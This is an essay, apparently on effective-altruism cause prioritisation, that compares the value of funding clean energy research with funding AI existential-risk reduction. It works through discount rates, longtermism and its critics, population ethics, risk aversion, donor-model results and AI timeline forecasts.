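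American officials have largely stopped using these numbers. In May 2025 the White House told federal agencies not to put a money value on climate damage unless the law plainly requires it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). The memo (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*) repeats President Trump's charge that the calculation is logically deficient and has a poor basis in science. According to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025), the memo says the occasions for such analysis are expected to be "few to none". EPA has also said it is revisiting the metric. A policy change is not new evidence about climate damage, so a private donor can still use the 2023 values.

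### The years at stake in extinction

Only part of the Ramsey rule applies to extinction. A dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but a year of a rich person's life does not, so the growth term drops out and pure time preference remains. The other thing that matters is how long humanity would have lasted anyway. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The chance of still being here after *t* years is e^(−ht), and pure time preference gives that year a weight of e^(−dt). With a constant population, adding up all future years gives

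discounted years at stake = 1 ÷ (d + h)

With Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent rate of pure time preference and no other extinction risk, preventing extinction saves the equivalent of 67 years of human life on Earth. With no pure time preference and a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, it saves the equivalent of 1,000 years. If the yearly risk is 0.0001 per cent, it saves the equivalent of a million years.

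This can be applied to the break-even risk reduction by assuming that each person who dies from heat or in an extinction loses 40 years of life. The thresholds then fall in proportion to the years at stake.

| What counts | Years at stake | Break-even cut per $1 million, against direct research at $13 per tonne | Against advocacy at $0.25 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 40 | 2 in a billion | 110 in a billion |
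| d = 1.5%, h = 0 | 67 | 1.3 in a billion | 66 in a billion |
| d = 0, h = 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.08 in a billion | 4 in a billion |
| d = 0, h = 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 0.00008 in a billion | 0.004 in a billion |

The lower rows overstate the case for AI safety, because they still count only heat deaths up to 2100 on the energy side. If today's carbon dioxide kept killing people at the same yearly rate for 1,000 years, and the yearly extinction risk were 0.1 per cent, the threshold against direct research would rise from 0.08 to about 0.7 in a billion, about a third of the figure for people alive now. People will probably adapt to heat long before the 1,000 years are up, but the calculation shows how much of AI safety's advantage comes from stopping the count of climate deaths at 2100. A longer future favours AI safety only to the extent that climate harm fades while extinction is permanent.

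These thresholds can be compared with estimates of what AI safety money achieves. In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024), a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that existential-risk researchers in surveys typically estimate that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk per $1 billion. This equals 10 to 1,000 in a billion per $1 million. Even the low end of that range beats direct energy research in every row, but advocacy at $0.25 per tonne could do better or worse than AI safety in the first two. However, these researchers work in the field and have no results to check their estimates against.

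### The case for the very long run

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the best-known philosophical case for AI safety in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those with the best effects more than a century from now. Their premises are that the future could contain an enormous number of people and that we can predictably affect it.

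The second premise is harder to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, since nobody can reverse it.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives a lowest estimate of about 10^14 future people, or ten billion a century for a million years. It assumes that $1 billion of well-aimed AI safety work would cut existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. Under the paper's main estimate of 10^24 future people, each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives.

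On the lowest estimate, $1 million of AI safety work saves the equivalent of a million lives, whereas the same amount of direct energy research saves about 17 lives from heat. This comparison omits the effect of energy research on extinction risk. At $13 per tonne, $1 million of energy research averts about 77,000 tonnes of emissions. If the world emits another 2,000 billion tonnes and the existential risk from climate change is proportional to emissions, this removes about 4 parts in 100 million of that risk. The chance of existential catastrophe then falls by 0.04 in a billion on Ord's estimate of the climate risk (1 in 1,000), or by 0.0004 in a billion on Halstead's (1 in 100,000).

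Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI equals 10 in a billion per $1 million, so AI safety work does roughly 260 to 26,000 times as much for the long future as direct energy research. This advantage doesn't grow with the number of future people, because both grants protect the same future. Energy advocacy at $0.25 per tonne reduces it to between 5 and 500 times. The astronomical figures come from counting AI safety's effect on the whole future but only clean energy's effect on this century.

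### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of longtermism, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that pessimism about existential risk undermines the case for reducing it. If every century is dangerous, helping humanity survive this one mostly preserves a future that will soon end anyway.

His simplest model gives each century that humanity survives a value of *v* and a risk of extinction of *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* now, (1 − r)v on average from the next century, (1 − r)²v from the one after, and so on. These add up to

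value of surviving this century = v ÷ r

Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so

gain = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth ten years of human life at present levels, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Removing all of it is worth one century.

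A century of life for 8.2 billion people is still 820 billion years. To match the 17 lives that direct energy research saves, $1 million of AI safety work would have to remove a little under a billionth of this century's risk. If spending is $3 billion a year with logarithmic returns, as assumed earlier, and the risk is 3 per cent, doubling the spending would have to remove about 0.002 per cent of the risk. The threshold would be about ten times higher if climate deaths continued for 1,000 years. Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't make direct energy research the better option.

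His result is weaker if each century is worth more than the last. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the gain becomes f × v ÷ r, which is five times as much as before at a risk of 20 per cent. But under this assumption, higher risk makes the work less valuable, and most people who worry about AI assume the opposite.

### Whether the danger will pass

The usual response is to claim that humanity is in a dangerous period, often called the time of perils, after which risk will fall to almost nothing. Let *v* be the value of one century. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, compared with 5*v* if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth 200 × *f* × *v*.

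The risk has to fall soon and very steeply. The factor of 200 drops to about 28 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead of one, and to 20 if the later risk is 1 per cent a century rather than 0.1 per cent.

Clatterbuck describes a model by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán that combines several paths for risk with several for growth. In the model, the future is 110 million times as valuable with a time of perils followed by very fast growth as it is with constant risk and no growth. She concludes that nobody should be confident about how valuable the future is.

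There is some evidence that the natural background risk of extinction is tiny. Based on humanity's survival for roughly 300,000 years, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. So if we ever got the dangers we create ourselves under control, the remaining risk could be very low, though this survival record is not evidence about whether we will.

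Some people expect settlements on other planets to reduce existential risk. These would protect humanity from an asteroid or a pandemic, but a hostile AI system could follow people into space. Others hope that a well-designed AI system would manage all the other risks. If they are right, the next few decades are extremely important, but their argument assumes a technology nobody has built. It also implies that the people most optimistic about what AI could do have the strongest reason to work on its dangers.

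The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of income on safety. In his model, existential risk rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done. Faster growth can then get humanity through the dangerous period sooner. Cheap clean energy could therefore reduce other risks slightly by speeding up growth, but not if it also brought dangerous AI forward.

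A time of perils is still only a plausible guess. But if someone gives it a 1 per cent chance and otherwise accepts Thorstad's constant risk, the factor of 200 averages out at about 3, so the expected value of AI safety work roughly triples. On the more extreme assumptions, that 1 per cent chance would determine the result.

The value of reducing a risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Clatterbuck notes that a safety law Congress overturns after five years has far less expected value than one that lowers risk for a century. Energy research has an advantage here because advances such as cheaper batteries can't be repealed.

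### Whether failing to create people is a loss

All of these calculations count a life that never begins as a loss. This follows from the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the total amount of welfare in them. Many people find this odd because they think we have strong reasons to make people happy but little or no reason to bring more happy people into existence.

If failing to create people is no loss, the case for preventing extinction rests only on the interests of people who will be alive at the time, not on the generations who might live over the next million years. AI safety can still be worth a great deal of money on this view, as Jones's model indicates.

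The effect on the case for clean energy depends on the version of this view. On a strict version, an act is bad only if it is worse for some particular person. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is a problem for climate policy. A major change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Warming is then not worse for any of them unless their lives are not worth living. Distant climate harm therefore does not count, and neither does distant extinction harm. Nearer harm mostly still counts, because someone who dies of heat at eighty in 2090 was born in 2010.

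A looser version is more popular, and it is the most favourable to energy research. It counts harm to anyone who will exist, including people killed by climate change in 2400, but doesn't count it as a loss if extinction prevents future generations from existing. If heat deaths continue for 1,000 years, as assumed earlier, direct energy research saves about 12 times as many lives, and the break-even cut rises from 2 to about 26 in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10 in a billion for AI safety would then be too low to break even, although most of the range from surveyed researchers would be high enough. If people adapt to heat within 200 years, the break-even cut is only about 5 in a billion.

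Another, less common view is that the future may contain more suffering than happiness. Clatterbuck warns that the worst case may be survival in terrible conditions, such as a permanent AI dictatorship, rather than extinction. This favours work against AI-enabled tyranny over work that only keeps humanity alive.

### Extra weight for the poor

Economists can also use η to compare losses to people who live at the same time. If η is 1, a dollar lost by someone who lives on $3,000 a year matters 20 times as much as a dollar lost by someone who lives on $60,000. They call this equity weighting, and it can increase the social cost of carbon many times over, because warming does much of its damage in hot, poor countries.

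Suppose half of the damage from a tonne falls on people with each of these incomes. Measured in the richer person's dollars, the weighted damage is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1, or 10.5 times the unweighted figure, which raises a social cost of carbon of $190 to about $2,000. Measured in the poorer person's dollars, the same damage comes to only about $100. The richer person's dollars are the right unit for a rich donor deciding how to spend a dollar.

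A higher η makes climate damage matter more when it is applied between rich and poor people today, but less when it is applied between us and our descendants, because they will probably be richer. Economists who apply η only over time therefore leave out the effect that favours climate action.

But weighting helps clean energy relative to AI safety by less than the jump from $190 to $2,000 suggests. Money-based models commonly value a life in proportion to national income, and the world's average income is roughly a sixth of America's. Valuing every life equally, at the American figure, would raise the money value of preventing extinction about sixfold, so in this example weighting favours energy by a factor of less than two. Comparisons in lives, such as the break-even figures, already count rich and poor people equally, so weighting changes them only if they also include harm other than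 death.

Giving extra weight to benefits for the poor may most strengthen the case for a third option, direct aid such as cash transfers and bed nets. This aid reaches poor people soon, while a cheaper electrolyser may reach them in thirty years or not at all. Someone with this priority might also favour technologies that poor people will use, such as small solar systems for villages without a power line.

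### Extra weight for justice

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Rich countries have emitted far more carbon dioxide per person than the countries that warming will hurt most, so their citizens may have a stronger duty to stop the damage than to help with a problem they did not cause. If harm we cause counts ten times as much as harm we fail to prevent, the cut in AI existential risk needed to break even with direct energy research rises from 2 to about 21 in a billion.

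Nobody has a good way to choose the ten. A duty to stop harming others also supports cutting one's own emissions or paying compensation more strongly than it supports funding a laboratory whose work may fail. AI involves a similar injustice, because a few companies in a few countries are imposing a risk on everyone else, including billions of people who have no vote where those companies operate. On this view, the companies and their governments owe most of the safety spending, which may leave an ordinary donor with a stronger personal duty on climate.

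### Animals

Warming affects far more animals than people, but nobody knows whether it makes the animals' lives better or worse overall. It will enlarge some wild populations and shrink others. Whether a smaller population is good or bad depends on whether the typical fish or insect experiences more suffering than enjoyment, and most insects die soon after hatching. Someone who gives great moral weight to wild animals therefore can't be sure that averting a tonne of carbon dioxide helps them.

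The effects on farmed animals are a little clearer. Heat waves kill chickens and cattle in crowded sheds. But cheap energy makes people richer, and richer people have usually eaten more meat. Cheap energy could also lower the cost of growing meat from cells, which needs a lot of power.

It is also uncertain whether reducing AI risk would be good or bad for animals. Human extinction would end factory farming, while a long human future could abolish it or spread it much further. Giving animals high moral weight therefore does little to settle the choice between clean energy and AI safety, and is a much stronger reason to favour work on animals directly. Clatterbuck reports calculations by her colleague Laura Duffy that count only the next 120 to 180 years. With Rethink Priorities' animal weights, campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as existential-risk work in every plausible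 case.

### Aversion to risk

So far each grant has been valued at its average result. Clatterbuck distinguishes three ways a reasonable person might depart from this. Some people want above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, which tends to favour work on existential risk. Others want to be confident that their own money makes a difference, and a third group dislikes bets with unknown odds. Both of these last two attitudes favour proven health programmes.

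Energy research falls somewhere in between. A single battery grant will probably achieve nothing, but a donor who funds fifty can be fairly sure that some will work. A donor who funds fifty AI safety grants can't be as sure, because all of them may be useless if the danger was never real. Climate work can also appeal to people concerned about worst-case outcomes, if they choose technologies that would matter most in a very hot future.

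Backfire is a bigger concern for AI work than for clean energy research. In Duffy's calculations, existential-risk projects with a high chance of backfiring quickly became worse than doing nothing once she added some aversion to having no effect or to unknown odds. Clatterbuck speculates that AI governance and testing are fairly safe choices, that a pause in development is riskier, and that building new AI capabilities is worse. A cautious donor could therefore still fund AI safety but choose grants that are less likely to backfire.

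### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a model of these disagreements to divide donations among causes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model starts with a range of possible results for each charitable fund it covers. It then scores the funds under several worldviews, which differ in their weights for animals and for different human benefits, their attitudes to risk, and their discounts for effects that may fade or that nobody can predict. The model allocates money $2 million at a time, using six methods of combining the worldviews, and reduces a fund's returns as it receives more.

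Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses an earlier version of the model to show how easily the ranking can change. Its example starts with $10 million, no weight for animals and a small weight for effects more than 500 years away.

| Fund | Score if risk-neutral | Score if sceptical of extreme successes |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
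| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The sceptical setting counts the lowest 97.5 per cent of simulated results in full and then reduces the weight steeply, to 1 per cent at the 99th percentile. Discounting the best results in this way moves the whole $10 million from pandemic prevention to global health. The AI fund drops from far above GiveWell to the lowest of the three, because most of its value came from a few huge successes and its other results were harmful on average.

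The method of combining views matters as much. If a donor has 80 per cent confidence in the sceptical view and divides the money in proportion to confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, pandemic prevention gets everything, because a fifth of 10^31 is still far more than 20,000. In another example, a donor divides $100 million in proportion to confidence and has 40 per cent confidence in a view that counts a chicken's suffering at 0.4 of a human's, so animal funds receive $40 million.

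The model doesn't yet include any climate fund, so it doesn't directly test clean energy. Rethink Priorities hopes to add one and warns that a missing cause is not necessarily less effective. GiveWell loses to AI under the neutral setting and beats it under the sceptical one. Energy research would probably do the same, though this is an inference from one example. The sceptical setting would also hurt energy advocacy, because cutting off the top results would make Hillebrandt's figure of $0.02 per tonne much less impressive.

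In its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities says that beliefs about animals, risk and the predictability of the future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. It also discloses grants from Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, both of which run funds that it rates. Users can change the assumptions, which is the best protection against any bias. But Rethink Priorities admits that its model includes non-utilitarian theories only as rough proxies, so it is unlikely to represent strong views about justice well.

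### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Multiplying probabilities by values implies that a large enough benefit outweighs any certain one, no matter how small the chance of achieving it. Philosophers call this uncomfortable consequence fanaticism. A stranger who promises to save 10^40 lives in return for your wallet is almost certainly lying, but a one-in-10^30 chance that he is telling the truth would be worth ten billion lives on average.

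Critics say that longtermist arguments for AI safety have the same structure. A 3 per cent chance of extinction is not tiny, but a donor who gives $1 million lowers it by perhaps only 10 in a billion. Defenders reply that people act on small probabilities all the time. People vote even though one vote almost never decides an election, and they wear seat belts even though a belt almost never saves a life on a given trip.

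A simple alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the answer then depends on how people divide the money. A donor with $1 million would ignore AI safety, but a government with $1 billion could buy a thousand times the reduction, which would give it a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would have to take seriously. A thousand donors following the rule would each refuse to fund work that they should all want to fund together.

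In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of trades. The first exchanges a certain benefit for a 99.9 per cent chance of one ten times as large, and each later trade multiplies the benefit by ten again and reduces the chance of getting it by the same small proportion. Each trade looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 20,000, and more trades can make it as low as you like. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of avoiding the final gamble is hard to accept, because it requires either refusing one of the trades or denying that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

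A less philosophical objection, that nobody knows the tiny probabilities, seems stronger. An earlier Rethink Priorities model, from 2023, drew 150,000 random combinations of inputs for each run. When it allowed a long future, the average value of existential-risk work switched between positive and negative from run to run, and settled only after billions of draws. Most of the value depended on how long our successors survive and how fast they spread through space. Errors in such inputs don't reliably cancel out, and a link between the chance that the work backfires and the speed of expansion could make the average hugely negative.

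For that reason, the model stopped counting after 1,000 years by default. If a donor does the same, or counts only people alive now, AI safety work that reduces existential risk by 10 in a billion per $1 million still saves about 80 lives, compared with 17 for direct energy research and about 900 for advocacy at $0.25 per tonne. Rejecting fanaticism therefore removes the largest claims for AI safety but doesn't settle which option is better, and the estimates of what each grant achieves matter more than the size of the future.

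## Forecasts of AI progress and the value of energy research

Clean energy research usually takes a decade or more to cut emissions. A grant made today achieves less if AI can do the same research in that time, and almost nothing if AI destroys humanity first. The value of energy research therefore depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates of that date differ by more than twenty years.

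### When advanced AI might arrive

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean a system that an AI company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

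In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend the same recent acceleration, so they are not very independent. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in its modelling.

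The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

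Different definitions explain only part of the gap. An AI company could replace its own researchers well before AI could do most of the work of lawyers and accountants. But Lifland and colleagues also give about an even chance before 2028 to their second milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder to reach than AGI as the institute defines it. Forecasts without a definition are of little use. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

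The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI fully automated coding in 2027. By January 2026, the group expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his own date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates were unstable partly because of the forecasting method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they used to extrapolate the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation.

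Neither the earliest nor the latest forecasts have a very good record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The expert median of 2050 therefore looks late, especially as the panel answered months before METR's estimate. But 18 months of faster-than-expected progress does not establish that AI will do every office job by 2028.

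### Whether AI will do the research itself

AI already speeds up parts of energy research. Dugoua and Moscona describe a project in which AI cut a list of over 100,000 possible battery materials to a few hundred within weeks. Another system uses data from a battery's first 100 to 150 charges to predict how long it will last, with an average error of about 9 per cent, which saves thousands of hours of testing. Robotic laboratories can make and test new materials without a person choosing each experiment. If much more capable systems did such work on a large scale, a laboratory might spend ten years on a problem that AI could later solve in months. A donor who expects this might prefer to delay funding energy research.

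The usual reply is that ideas are only a small part of the work. Somebody still has to build a pilot plant, run it long enough to find out what breaks, get permits, raise money for a factory and connect the product to a grid. Ackva told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that difficulty getting permits was among the most plausible reasons the American climate effort might fail despite plenty of money. He also noted that China, India and Indonesia have many young coal plants that their owners are unlikely to retire just because renewables are cheap.

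Opinion surveys give the reply some support. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes one in which Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year. Such modest growth would be hard to reconcile with AI rebuilding the energy system in a few years. However, superforecasters have recently underestimated AI, so they may also be underestimating its economic effects.

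The reply also weakens part of the case for energy research. If permits, factories and grids hold progress back, another laboratory discovery is worth less today too. The case for demonstration plants is stronger than the case for searching for new battery materials, because AI is already good at that search, while even a very capable AI system may need data from a working plant to learn how the equipment fails. A donor who expects advanced AI within ten years could reasonably keep funding energy research but move money from battery materials to demonstration plants.

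The effect on a grant's expected value is simple to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI arrives before the research pays off, and *s* the share of the research's value that would then remain:

expected share of value = (1 − p) + p × s

If *p* is 50 per cent and *s* is 10 per cent, the research keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 per cent, of its value. This raises the cost per tonne averted from the earlier figure of $13 to about $24. The 10 per cent is an average over very different outcomes. Extinction would leave none of the value, whereas half might remain if AI invents new technologies but factories still take years to build.

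The table keeps *s* at 10 per cent and converts forecasts into values of *p* by assuming that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives.

| Even chance of advanced AI within | Value left if research pays off in 3 years | Value left if it pays off in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 13% |
| 10 years | 83% | 55% |
| 24 years | 93% | 77% |

The first row is close to the AI Futures Project's view and the last to the expert median of 2050. The value of a ten-year project differs sixfold between these rows. That difference is large for a laboratory director but small compared with the hundredfold range in researchers' estimates of what AI safety money achieves, so AI timelines alone rarely determine which cause is better.

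### Ackva's argument about timing

Ackva has a separate reason to think the chance to influence emissions is shrinking. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described climate change as a race between clean technology getting cheaper and people building equipment that will burn fossil fuels for decades. A few decisions can have large effects in either direction. Early subsidies in a few places made solar power cheaper for the whole world, while China's coal plants from the 2000s may run for decades. As more of these decisions are made, less remains to influence. Ackva estimated that the main paths would be largely fixed in 10 to 15 years, which means between 2033 and 2038 if counted from 2023. 80,000 Hours cited this estimate when it demoted climate change.

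Donors can influence climate policy sooner than students who are still preparing for a career. After the 2020 election, Ackva's fund gave money to the Clean Air Task Force and Carbon180 to influence the climate spending that Congress passed in 2022. Ackva pointed out that if people do most of their good from their mid-thirties on, someone who was 22 in 2023 would reach that age around 2035, when there may be fewer decisions left to influence. He therefore told young people to be more sceptical of a climate career that would take ten years to have an effect than of donating now.

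Ackva meant this as an average, and mentioned Greta Thunberg as someone who was right to ignore it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a young person might instead learn the skills the world would need if climate policy had failed by the 2040s, and Ackva thought that made sense. He also favoured experience that transfers to other causes, such as working with governments. For people who do choose climate work, charities had told him that unglamorous fields such as cement and high-temperature heat were short of talent.

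The argument also counts against slow energy research. A ten-year project that starts in 2026 would finish in 2036, when the period in which it would be useful may already be ending. It could still matter in cement or steel, where there are few cheap clean alternatives and many plants will need replacing later.

The estimate of 10 to 15 years is a grantmaker's judgement, and events since then only partly support it. Founders Pledge, where Ackva works, considers the shift to renewables, electric cars and electric heating locked in, largely because China is committed to it. But Ackva writes in its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* that the political risks he had warned about have largely materialised in the United States and Europe, so policy, at least, does not yet look fixed.

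### Electricity for data centres

AI also uses energy. Dugoua and Moscona cite International Energy Agency estimates that data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI used 416 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and could use between 700 and more than 1,700 TWh by 2035. The top figure would be about 4 per cent of world demand, less than air conditioning already used in 2022. If gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour supplied all the growth, yearly emissions would rise by 0.1 to 0.5 billion tonnes, or at most about 1 per cent of today's total.

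Local effects could be much larger. Data centres may use up to 9.1 per cent of American electricity by 2030 and as much as half of Virginia's. There is good evidence that demand is growing, but AI companies publish little about their energy use, so nobody can narrow the projections much.

The evidence that this demand brings new money into clean power is mixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investing in nuclear energy, and Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from the Three Mile Island plant, where reopening a closed reactor adds clean supply. If a company instead buys the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's previous customers may have to burn more gas. Dugoua and Moscona treat it as an open question how often such contracts add new supply. They also cite modelling in which AI demand raises electricity prices and emissions if it grows faster than clean power.

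Founders Pledge suggests, without giving data, that rising energy demand might do more to reduce emissions than concern about the climate has, because it forces politicians to make clean energy easier to build. If this is right, private investors will pay for more of the reactors and geothermal plants that donors now support, and additional donations to them will achieve less.

### Whether cheap energy would speed up AI

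Making electricity cheaper could bring dangerous AI systems forward if electricity is a large part of the cost of AI, but the share looks small for at least one older model. Dugoua and Moscona quote a rough estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours and cost about $100 million. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity cost $4 million, or 4 per cent of the total. Halving the price of electricity would therefore buy about 2 per cent more computing for the same money. If the computing used to train AI quadruples every year, 2 per cent is about five days of growth.

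Even a short acceleration of AI could matter. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that AI risk is 3 per cent and that each month of extra preparation lowers it by 1 per cent of its level. A year of the world's public low-carbon research, at $43 billion and $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, prevents about 750,000 deaths from heat. Bringing dangerous AI forward by about nine days would cancel that benefit. One year's research will not halve the price of electricity, and even halving it would bring AI forward by only five days, so the effect through price seems too small to make energy research harmful.

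Power shortages could matter more than power prices. 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model treated power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply as factors slowing AI progress. If power is the tightest limit, a quicker way to build power plants could bring AI forward by more than nine days. The evidence for this is thin, because including power shortages in a model doesn't measure what more electricity would do. Energy research that takes ten years can't speed up AI that arrives in 2027, so the worry applies mainly if AI takes longer. A cautious donor can avoid most of this risk by funding cleaner cement or steel instead of new power plants.

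### What the forecasts mean for AI safety work

An earlier arrival of advanced AI leaves less time for AI safety work but makes each year's delay more harmful. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, a student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help prepare for it, and a foundation that waits until 2032 to spend its money may find nothing left to influence. Ackva's warning about slow careers then applies even more strongly to AI safety than to climate. If AI arrives around 2050, the doctorate is worthwhile, and waiting a few years to learn which methods work may do little harm.

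If returns are logarithmic, an extra $1 million does good in proportion to its share of total spending. At $3 billion a year, the world would spend $6 billion on AI risk over two years, or $72 billion over 24. The extra $1 million would therefore do twelve times as much good in the two-year case if solvability (the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in spending) were the same in both. But some research can't be hurried, because each experiment depends on the last. If solvability is less than a twelfth as high when only two years remain, the short forecast makes AI safety work less valuable.

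The same forecast also changes the value of the energy research it competes with. With a 3 per cent risk, and counting only present lives, AI safety work matches ten-year energy research at $13 per tonne if doubling its total spending removes the following share of the risk:

- about 0.004 per cent if there is an even chance of advanced AI within two years
- about 0.27 per cent if there is an even chance within 24 years

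Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon favour spending on AI safety over energy research, unless so little time remains that extra money would hardly help. They favour some kinds of safety work more than others. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a campaign for a pause delayed advanced AI by ten years, safety researchers would have more time, and a ten-year energy project started today would regain almost all its value.
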